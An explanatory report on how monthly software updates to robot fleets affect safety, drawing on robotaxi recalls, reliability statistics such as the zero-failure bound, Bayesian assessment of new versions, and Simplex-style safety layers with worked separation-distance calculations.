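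Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have each recalled a whole fleet after a single event. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty car that drove through heavy smoke into the scene of a fire. That recall covered 105 vehicles with software installed since 23 April 2026, but Zoox does not say that the April release introduced the fault.

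If earlier versions have the fault too, going back to one doesn't help. Waymo had not finished a correction for flooded roads, so on the day of the event it used weather controls and map changes to keep the fleet away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The maker of a robot arm could similarly lower its speed limit or suspend one task until a correction was ready. This only works if the maker knows which conditions are dangerous.

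Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 because its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at speed. The software either failed to recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 such events: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. The software dated back to March 2022, and Waymo did not identify a particular release as the cause.

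Ten dangerous movements a day is an average, but shared software can make failures come in bursts, because identical machines are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. For warehouse robots, the trigger might be a new kind of shiny packaging that arrives at hundreds of sites in the same week. The fleet could run for months without trouble and then have most of its incidents within a few days.

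Shared faults are not new. If a manufacturer designs a press with an unsuitable valve, every press of that model has the valve. Most of the robotaxi recalls are closer to this than to a bad update, and they could have happened even if the companies had never changed their software. But a factory needs years to build 10,000 presses, and accidents with the first few hundred can lead to a better valve in the rest. An update can put a new fault into 10,000 machines within days, including machines that have worked safely for years.

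### What the pooled data can show

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes how a company can find a pattern in its fleet's data. After a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn and stopped partly in front of oncoming traffic on 26 August 2025, the company searched its data for similar events. By 5 December, it had found 62 cases in which a vehicle crossed a lane line unnecessarily near a junction. The recall covered 332 vehicles, most of which may never have made this error.

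A fault that only makes a common event slightly more common is harder to spot. Suppose the 10,000 robots normally have a total of 100 unexplained stops a day, and a faulty update adds ten. The daily total normally varies by about 10 (the square root of 100), so one bad day is weak evidence of a fault. Over nine days, the normal total would be 900, give or take 30, and the fault would add 90. An increase of three standard deviations is a good reason to investigate, but by then the fault has caused 90 extra stops. A site with one robot would need about 250 years of data to detect the same 10% increase.

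Some events never show up in the data as failures. If the software doesn't recognise a construction zone, it may record the drive through it as ordinary driving. A robot arm that fails to detect a person will not log a close pass. An outside observer has to notice these cases. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Public schools in Atlanta recorded six more. A factory could similarly check a robot's logs against separate cameras, but it would need a reason to do so.

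### From the first event to the fix

The companies took very different amounts of time to act:

| Case | Machines | Origin of the fault | Main response | Time from first known event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | Appeared with the August 2025 release | All cars updated | 56 days |
| Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | No release named | Driving restricted | Same day |
| Waymo, freeway roadworks | 3,871 | No release named | All cars updated, after temporary restrictions | 79 days |
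| Zoox, lane crossings | 332 | Several causes | Second of two updates | 115 days |
| Zoox, heavy smoke | 105 | No release named | All cars updated | 25 days |
| Cruise, response after a collision | 950 | Probably old | Driverless fleet paused | 24 days |
| CrowdStrike | About 8.5 million | Old flaw, triggered by the July 2024 file | File withdrawn | 78 minutes |

The times are not strictly comparable, because restricting a fleet is quicker than correcting its software. They also count from the first event the company knows about, and there may have been earlier ones.

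Companies usually took longer to identify a fault and decide on a fix than to send it out. Waymo's school-bus fix reached the whole fleet in 12 days, but the decision to send it came 38 days after the first known event. Cruise spent about three weeks on driving records and simulations because the circumstances were rare. Zoox found that its vehicles were crossing lane lines for several reasons, including mislabelled double-parked cars and unexpected changes of route, and its first update fixed only some of them. CrowdStrike could act within 78 minutes partly because a crashed computer is easy to recognise, whereas a robot that occasionally moves too close to people is much harder to notice.

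A company may also wrongly believe it has fixed a fault. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the school-bus fix had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. The agency has not yet reached a conclusion, and the later incidents may have other causes.

Waymo cars also had trouble with closed freeway lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company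 filed two recalls days after the ban. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

One of these recalls concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a correction at the end of November. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected before it filed the recall. The June update may have failed to solve the roadworks problem, or the autumn incidents may have had a new cause. Either way, a maker can't treat a fault as fixed just because every machine has the update.

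A robotaxi fleet can be safer on average than human drivers and still have faults that affect every vehicle, so these recalls don't mean that robotaxis are more dangerous. Rivers notes that Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes. A low average crash rate is a good reason to allow the fleet on the road, but it is little help in predicting what the next update will do.

### Robots that are not cars

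The robotaxi companies were in an unusually good position to react. Waymo and Zoox own all the vehicles they recalled, and Cruise's belonged to Cruise or General Motors. They could see which software each car was running and take the whole fleet off the road without asking a customer. A company that sells warehouse robots to hundreds of employers has less control. Some customers may keep their robots off the internet, refuse to share logs that reveal how their business works, or postpone an update until after the busy season. The maker then has less data for detecting a fault and takes longer to correct it.

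A factory robot also has some advantages over a car. In a fenced cell with a working light curtain, most of the ten dangerous movements a day would happen with nobody in reach. An arm can usually stop safely where it is, whereas a car that stops on a freeway can cause a crash. But these advantages depend on the faulty update leaving the safety functions intact, and they are smaller for robots that work among people.

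The robotaxi recalls are public because the vehicles are subject to road safety law. A warehouse robot arm is not a motor vehicle, so its maker doesn't file recall reports with NHTSA, and the death records that Layne searched do not identify the maker or the software. The robotaxi cases show that shared faults occur and how companies deal with them, but not how often such faults occur in other robots.

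An attacker who takes over the update channel can reach every robot the maker can. The signature on each file offers no protection if the attacker can also sign files. Data pooled from the robots may not give much warning either. An accidental fault usually shows up in a few robots before it has done much harm, but an attacker could hide a malicious change until every robot has installed it.

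## How much evidence does each new version need?

Before any customer's robot installs a new version, the maker would ideally know how often that version fails dangerously. The most direct evidence is a long run without a dangerous failure. For rare failures, a short calculation shows that the run must be longer than a monthly release schedule allows.

### The zero-failure bound

If a version of the software fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT). At a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours, it has a 37 percent chance of running a million hours without one. A single failure-free run of that length is therefore weak evidence that the rate is lower.

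To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5 percent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so λ ≈ 3/T

After T clean hours, the maker can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/T. If the true rate were higher, a clean run that long would happen less than one time in 20. The table applies this to a test hall where 100 robots run around the clock, and to the example fleet, whose 10,000 robots together run 100,000 hours a day.

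| Rate to rule out (per hour) | Clean hours needed | Test hall | Example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 12.5 days | 3 working hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 125 days | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3.4 years | 30 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years | 300 days |

A rate of 10⁻⁶ is the upper limit of PL d, the usual level for a robot's protective stop. It is only a point of comparison here, because PL d applies to safety functions and not to a robot's other behavior, such as how it picks up a box.

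The table gives the shortest possible times. To show a rate below 10⁻⁶ with 99 percent confidence, the fleet needs 46 days instead of 30. At the original 95 percent confidence level, it needs about 47 days if one dangerous failure occurs. If the robots' logs miss half of the dangerous failures, it needs 60 days even if it records no dangerous failures.

With monthly updates, the fleet completes its 30 failure-free days just as the next version arrives. By then, every site has had the old version for a month. If that version's true rate of dangerous failures was 10⁻⁵ per hour, it has caused about 30 of them.

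Updating once a year would leave time to show a rate below 10⁻⁷, but every site would still be exposed from the first day, and known faults would stay in the fleet longer. A maker whose robots make ten dangerous movements a day can't sensibly spend three years testing the fix in a hall. The hall is still useful for finding common faults. If a version fails once in 10,000 hours, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one failure will occur in the hall within two weeks.

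### The original arguments

Researchers worked out these limits in the early 1990s, mainly for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until its first expected failure would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

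Butler and Finelli of NASA call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ moderate. The robot yardstick of 10⁻⁶ is in the moderate range, where testing is slow but possible. But a robot fleet's software changes before the test is finished.

One shortcut is to fix each fault as it appears and use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the program has become. For six experimental programs, this method would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault that mattered.

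The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions should almost never fail together. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

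Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a program has run without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. After a month without failure, the example fleet would have an even chance of running another month without failure on the same software, and only about an 8 percent chance of running another twelve.

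They also show that long testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those left over rarely cause any. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault would cause an error in the example fleet about every 14 months, which may be tolerable, but a thousand of them would cause about two a day.

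Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only way to become confident in a fix seems to be another long run without a failure caused by it. In some large systems, reliability stopped improving after many fixes because the next fix was as likely to do harm as good.

Standards have adapted to this. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, reflects how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by statistical testing. Littlewood and Strigini also mention guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, under which nobody could assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed.

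In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock later applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Crashes are far more common than deaths, so showing that the crash rate is no worse would take only 1.6 million miles without a crash, or about a month for the same fleet.

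Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, objected on a mailing list in December 2025 that the fleet need not be limited to 100 cars, and he called one of the estimates from *Driving to Safety* "just silly". A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would cover in 14 years the distance that Kalra and Paddock expected to take 400 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place, which is different from asking whether cars already in mass operation have proved safe.

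Strigini's distinction matters for robots too, because a fleet of 10,000 collects evidence a hundred times as fast as a fleet of 100, but only after the maker has released the version. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) similarly argues that it may be impossible to judge the safety of driverless cars accurately until very many of them are on the road.

### Does the old version's record count?

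The calculations so far assume no prior knowledge about each version. But if the last version ran for a month without a dangerous failure and the update changed little, the old record seems relevant. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers have long used the history of older systems to assess new ones, typically mechanical ones.

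IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and the conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider it reasonable to object that this is too strict. A small change can make software much less reliable, but it rarely does. The hard part is working out how much evidence the old version's record provides about the new one.

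They use Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a belief, called a prior, and updates it as evidence comes in. Ordinarily, the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify so much detail, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may make the result too optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to provide only a few statements they can defend, which are then used to calculate the lowest confidence consistent with them.

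Take a single version first. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure, before any testing, that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ per hour, and wants to be 95 percent sure that it is below 10⁻⁶. In the worst case that fits this belief, there is a 90 percent chance that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁸ and a 10 percent chance that it is just above 10⁻⁶. The odds in favour of the lower rate start at 9 to 1, and T clean hours raise them to

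9 × e^((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁸) × T)

Reaching 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes about 755,000 clean hours, so the example fleet would need 7.5 days instead of 30. Salako and colleagues found the same proportional saving for a stricter claim. They needed 75.5 million clean runs to support a failure probability below 10⁻⁸, while the zero-failure bound would require 300 million.

The saving depends heavily on the initial belief:

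| Initial confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ | Clean days needed for 95 percent confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 |
| 70% | 21 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 7.5 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 50 percent confidence saves no testing, while one who starts at 95 percent needs no test. The main task is therefore to justify the initial belief. For conventional software, the assessor can use the specification, the code reviews and the developers' record with similar programs. A learned policy provides less of this evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to road testing and noted that it could help substantially if the car's design already gives strong reasons to expect safety. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this type of method to calculate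 the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

To use the old version's record, the assessor must also believe that the new version is no worse than the old one, and the exact form of this belief matters a lot. If the belief is that new versions are usually no worse than old ones, more clean hours on the old version at first reduce the testing that the new one needs, but eventually increase it without limit. This happens because an ordinary new version will be worse than an exceptionally good old one, and the general belief does not rule out that this is such a case.

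Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, use a stronger belief. The assessor believes, with some probability, that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one is. Clean hours on the old version then always help, but only up to a limit. Even if the old version has an unlimited clean record, confidence in the new version on its first day can be no higher than confidence that the change did no harm. If that confidence is 90 percent, the new version still needs 7.5 clean days of its own in the fleet to reach 95 percent.

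This stronger belief is reasonable for some changes. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the arm, the new version should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too. The belief is much harder to defend for a retrained grasping policy. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn that a change made to improve performance need not improve safety.

Monthly updates create another problem, because each version has only a month's record of its own when it is replaced. Any earlier evidence comes from older versions. If each update has a 99 percent chance of doing no harm, the chance that twelve in a row do no harm is about 89 percent. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe evidence that spans several changes as a more general problem, and their results as a first step towards solving it.

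A maker could also cite its record with previous updates. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. After n successes in n attempts, an observer with no prior opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). A maker would therefore need 18 harmless updates in a row, or a year and a half of monthly releases, to reach 95 percent. It would also have to know that all 18 were harmless, and a month of operation gives little evidence about rare failures. The formula also assumes that the next update is like the previous ones, so it would be a poor guide to the first update that teaches the robots a new task.

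### Why retraining can break what used to work

Retraining can change every weight in a policy, including those it uses for boxes it already handles well. If the new data show mostly shiny boxes, the policy may get somewhat worse at handling cardboard ones unless the data still include enough of them. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Developers can reduce the risk of a model forgetting earlier skills by mixing old data with the new, or by freezing most of the weights and training only a small part. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes continual learning, a field that trains models on one task after another while limiting what they forget. Forgetting can still happen, however. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) says that developers who adapt a robot to new conditions have to determine whether it keeps its earlier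 capabilities, and that new weights need validation before release.

An average can hide the damage. Suppose retraining changes how often the arm drops boxes as follows:

| Type of box | Share of boxes | Dropped before | Dropped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Cardboard | 90% | 0.5% | 1% |
| All | 100% | 2.45% | 1.1% |

The maker sees the total fall by more than half and has good reason to release the update. But the arm now drops twice as many cardboard boxes. If those are the heavy ones, the cell may have become more dangerous.

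Engineers can detect this particular change quickly. They need about 3,700 picks with each version to notice with reasonable certainty that the drop rate has doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent. At ten seconds per pick, one robot needs about ten hours for each version. But *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) reports that robotics researchers often run fewer than 50 trials to test policies that learn from demonstrations. By the zero-failure bound, even 50 perfect trials only rule out a failure rate above 6 percent.

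Deciding which conditions to test separately is a larger difficulty. A policy may have become worse only with cardboard boxes, in low light, with a worn suction cup. Ten kinds of box, ten lighting conditions, ten states of wear and ten positions make 10,000 combinations. Testing each one 3,700 times would keep all 100 robots in the test hall busy for six weeks, and the next version would be due by then. Zhou and colleagues also note that trials on real robots are noisy and slow, so even a planned comparison may not give a clear answer.

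An update can also break old behaviour even if the robot retains everything it had learned. With Waymo's school-bus fault, a test of the new predictions alone might have shown an improvement.

### Simulation

A simulator could supply the missing hours before release. A thousand simulated robots running at ten times normal speed would collect 3 million hours in 12.5 days, without putting anyone at risk.

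If the test hours are simulated, the zero-failure bound applies only to the simulated warehouse. Failure-free simulated hours are evidence only about failures that the simulator can reproduce, but the failure rate in a real warehouse also includes failures that it can't. Physics simulators only approximate contact and motion, as Zhou and colleagues note, and much of a gripping robot's work involves contact. If the simulated suction cup always seals properly, a billion simulated hours will not reveal that the real one slips on dusty cardboard.

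A maker can check the simulator by running the old version both in the simulator and at real sites. If the simulator correctly predicts how often the arm drops a box, the maker has good reason to trust it about drops, but less reason to trust it about an event that happens once in a million hours, because there are too few real cases for comparison. Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about mathematical models of reliability. Experiments can test these models only where failures are fairly common, and a model that is accurate there may be wrong about very rare failures.

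Simulation is better at finding faults than at proving their absence. Engineers can put the old and new versions through the same 100,000 situations and examine each case where the new version does worse. They can also simulate a person falling in front of a robot arm, which nobody should stage with a real person. If a simulated failure looks suspicious, they can try to reproduce it on a real robot with a dummy.

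Makers can also deliberately make a test harder than real use. Salako and colleagues explain when the results of such a test support a claim about real use. Suppose the retrained arm drops 2 percent of shiny boxes and 1 percent of cardboard ones. In a test where half the boxes are shiny, it drops 1.5 percent overall. At sites where only a tenth are shiny, it drops 1.1 percent, so the test result is a safe upper limit. The argument works with real or simulated boxes, but only if each type is as hard to grip in the test as on site. It also fails if the engineers are wrong about which boxes are difficult.

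Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road testing with simulation and other methods, but they expect some uncertainty about safety to remain when the public starts using the cars.

### Hours at one kind of site

Hours of failure-free operation at real sites avoid the simulator's errors, but they are evidence mainly about sites of the same kind. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. In 1993 there was no way to predict reliability in one environment from test results in another. Robots have this problem too. Zhou and colleagues describe robots' ability to cope with new objects, bodies and deployment conditions as uneven.

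Suppose 100 of the 10,000 robots work in cold stores, where frost forms on the boxes and staff wear thick jackets. These robots run 30,000 hours in a month. If the whole fleet goes a month without a dangerous failure, the maker can claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour for the fleet as a whole, but only below 10⁻⁴ per hour for the cold stores. A site with a single robot has 300 hours of its own, which can only rule out rates above one dangerous failure per 100 hours.

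The maker can apply the stronger figure to every site only by assuming that the sites are alike in whatever makes the software fail. This assumption is awkward because the machinery rules require integrators to assess each installation on the grounds that installations differ. It may be reasonable for 500 nearly identical warehouses owned by one retailer, but much less so for private homes.

The conditions a version encounters depend on when it is in use as well as where. In the northern hemisphere, a version released in June and replaced in July never encounters winter clothing or the packaging and temporary staff of the Christmas rush. The version running in December may have been in use for only a few days when it encounters them.

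Salako and colleagues treat a move to a new environment like a change of software. To use the old record, the assessor has to justify a belief that the new environment is no harder than the old one. A manufacturer could make that easier by recording the conditions at each site and counting clean hours separately for cold stores, narrow aisles and places open to visitors. Many of these totals would be small, but an employer with a cold store would at least know how little evidence there was for robots working in those conditions.

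## Can the software that changes be kept apart from the certified safety functions?

A maker does not need to know exactly how often a new policy makes dangerous movements if something else reliably stops them all. It could certify a small layer of hardware and software that limits the arm's speed, force and distance from people, and leave it unchanged for years. Everything above that layer, including the grasping policy, could change every month. The original assessment would stay valid because the part that protects people would not have changed since the day of sale.

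Keeping the software that changes apart from the certified safety functions is the strongest reply to the claim that certification does not carry over. The safety stop in the palletising cell fails dangerously about once in 12.5 million hours. Even if a bad update sent the arm towards someone every hour, the arm could not injure anyone until the stop failed. The maker would still want few such movements, but it could accept a test that rules out a rate above one in 10,000 hours. That test takes 12.5 days with 100 robots in a test hall, so the maker can finish it before any customer installs the update. This argument holds only if the stop covers every way in which the robot can hurt people.

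### From the safety controller to Simplex

Industrial arms already have part of this design. The safety controller checks the arm's position and speed and stops the arm if either exceeds a limit, regardless of the main controller's commands. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists the safety functions in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which include limits on speed, on the space the arm may enter, and on stopping time and distance.

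The Simplex architecture is a more general version. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade software safely while a system was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that improved a product on a pilot plant by making a small change to the control software. The line manager kept the change out of the factory, where the last attempt to modify the code had shut down the whole process.

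Extra copies of the computer would not have helped. Suppose three computers vote on each command. If engineers upgrade one of them, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the good one. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design with three components: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple controller that can keep the system out of danger, and a monitor that switches control between them. In a robot arm, the first controller could be a learned policy, and the second might only brake.

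The monitor is much easier to verify than the policy because it doesn't have to judge whether each command is good. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha compares the problem to sorting a list. A complicated program may sort quickly but make mistakes. A simple program can check the result, and a slow but proven one can sort the list again if the check fails. It is often impossible to tell whether a command to a physical machine is correct, but the monitor can work out whether the machine would still be recoverable afterwards. For a palletising arm, the monitor only has to check whether the arm could still stop in time, not decide which box it should pick next.

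Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller is based on the one for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer keeps upright by moving its base. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software and add any bugs they liked. The audience's changes could make the pendulum balance better, but not worse.

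Engineers disagree about how thoroughly to verify the backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach, which is to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller thoroughly so that the main controller does not need the same proof. In a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, for example, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards. In the other approach, the system stores a recently checked safe path and follows it if the next command fails the check. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that such checks can replace prior verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding despite occasionally giving unsafe commands.

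With this second design, a maker could update the backup too, as long as the checking program stayed fixed. But the checks need a model of how everything nearby may move, and people are harder to model than aircraft.

### What the maker has to prove

The fixed layer is only useful if an update cannot weaken it. Sha names three properties that designers must verify. The examples of what could go wrong apply them to a robot that receives monthly updates:

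| Property | What the maker must prove | How an update could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Faults in the changing software cannot corrupt the safety program | The installer overwrites a safety setting |
| Timeliness | The safety program always runs on time | A larger network overloads a processor that both programs share |
| Fault tolerance | The safety program works correctly despite faults elsewhere | Both programs rely on one camera, and the update changes its settings |

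Running the safety functions on a separate processor with its own memory, power supply and sensors prevents most interference from the policy. The maker can also restrict what the policy may request from the safety controller. For example, it might let the policy request a lower speed limit but never a higher one.

Safety settings also need protection. Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218 now covers how people configure safety functions, including the use of checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from the settings, and it changes if anyone alters a value. A warehouse manager who finds the same checksum before and after an update has good evidence that the safety limits have not changed. The comparison takes a minute and requires no knowledge of neural networks, but it does not show whether the robot will lift heavier boxes under the new policy.

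Safety functions can also depend on the changing software in ways that are harder to spot. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified. In its scheme, some of the thresholds at which the monitor intervenes come from tests before deployment. A threshold based on the failures of one version may be wrong for the next. The maker must either set thresholds that hold for any policy, such as a physical stopping distance, or check them again with every update.

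The policy can also wear out the safety layer by triggering more stops, a kind of indirect effect that TR 5469 covers under level C. The maker should at least monitor how often each version triggers a stop.

Any flaw in a fixed layer affects the whole fleet. If only a technician can load a new safety program, the maker has to arrange visits to 10,000 robots in 40 countries. Remote loading would avoid the visits, but the maker could send out a faulty program by mistake, or an attacker could send a malicious one. Requiring visits is probably the better choice, because a small program with a narrow job should rarely need changing.

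### A worked separation distance

One of the limits that such a layer can enforce is the protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which a robot can still stop before it reaches a person. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, and according to Hartmann and colleagues it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out its terms:

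S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the person walks at a constant speed v_h and the robot moves at speed v_r, reacts after time T and brakes at a constant rate a, the formula becomes

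S = v_h × (T + v_r/a) + v_r × T + v_r²/(2a) + margins

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s², and the margins add up to 0.2 metres. The table compares two robot speeds:

| Part of the distance | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.9 = 1.44 m |
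| Robot moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot moves while braking | 0.20 m | 0.80 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Total** | **1.30 m** | **2.64 m** |

Doubling the speed slightly more than doubles the distance. Almost half of the increase is because the robot takes longer to stop, which gives the person more time to walk towards it.

Suppose the safety controller stops the arm if it exceeds 1 m/s or if anyone comes within 1.3 metres. The maker then sends out a new planner, which plans different paths and sometimes commands 2 m/s. The arm may stop more often, but 1.3 metres is still enough separation, so the safety case still holds. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes a planner like this, which plans paths within fixed limits on separation and contact. Such an update would also rarely be a substantial modification in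 law.

A much smaller update could be far more dangerous. Suppose it leaves the planner and the 1.3 metres unchanged but raises the speed limit in the safety controller from 1 to 2 m/s. The safety case would no longer hold, because a person and the arm approaching each other at full speed would meet about 0.4 seconds after the sensor detects the person. The arm would still be moving at about 1.3 m/s, which is faster than its old top speed.

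The distance can also become too short even if nobody changes a setting. If a retrained policy starts lifting two boxes at once, and the extra weight means the arm can brake only half as hard, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 2.14 metres. A function that limits the stopping distance can slow the arm to compensate, provided the safety controller has the correct figure for the load.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, give an example in which weaker braking, a slower reaction and less certain position measurements raise the required distance from 1.90 to 2.86 metres. At a measured gap of 2 metres, the robot would seem safe by the original calculation but would be 86 centimetres too close. They also describe a hypothetical camera firmware update after which the robot still succeeds at 96 percent of its tasks, but its slowest reactions take 128 milliseconds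 instead of 72, over a limit of 100. A maker that checked only task success would miss the delay. If that camera were part of the separation monitoring, the extra 56 milliseconds would add about 15 centimetres to the required distance for a robot moving at 1 m/s.

Assumptions about people matter as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a maximum human speed of only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With the paper's other figures, the distance for an arm moving at 0.3 m/s is about 0.35 metres. It would be about 0.53 metres at the usual assumed human speed of 1.6 m/s.

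Engineers can also build the formula into the software that moves the arm. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this with a controller that predicts the smallest gap along the whole stopping path. This could make emergency stops rarer, but a maker that updates the controller every month still needs a separate safety check that the updates do not change.

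### Hazards that the layer does not measure

Speed and separation monitoring treats a moving robot as dangerous and a stationary one as safe, as Clara Vu of Veo Robotics explains in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*. This is nearly true of an arm that moves cardboard boxes, but less true of one that holds a kitchen knife, since someone can walk into the blade after the arm has stopped.

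Limits on contact force also leave some hazards uncovered. A limit that is safe when the gripper holds a sponge is not safe when it holds a knife, and hot soup can scald someone without any collision.

A robot that lifts a patient out of bed is a harder case. It can't keep its distance because it has to hold the person. If it stops halfway, the patient is left hanging in the air, and if it lets go, the patient falls. The safe action might be to finish the lift or to lower the patient again, depending on where the bed is and how the patient is lying. To choose between them, a fixed layer would need much of the same information as the policy.

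Slow and gentle movements can cause harm too. A palletising policy might make the arm stack a heavy box so badly that it falls on someone an hour later. The safety controller would not have stopped the arm, because every movement was within the limits.

Designers can sometimes add a limit for the task. A layer could keep a pan from tilting by more than a few degrees, or cover a knife whenever a person is within reach. Sha gives the example of an infusion pump that lets patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. The designers cannot verify the patient's decisions, but the pump as a whole still has to be safe. They can make it safe largely because the main danger depends on a single quantity, the dose. Loading a dishwasher involves many more dangers, and no single number measures them all.

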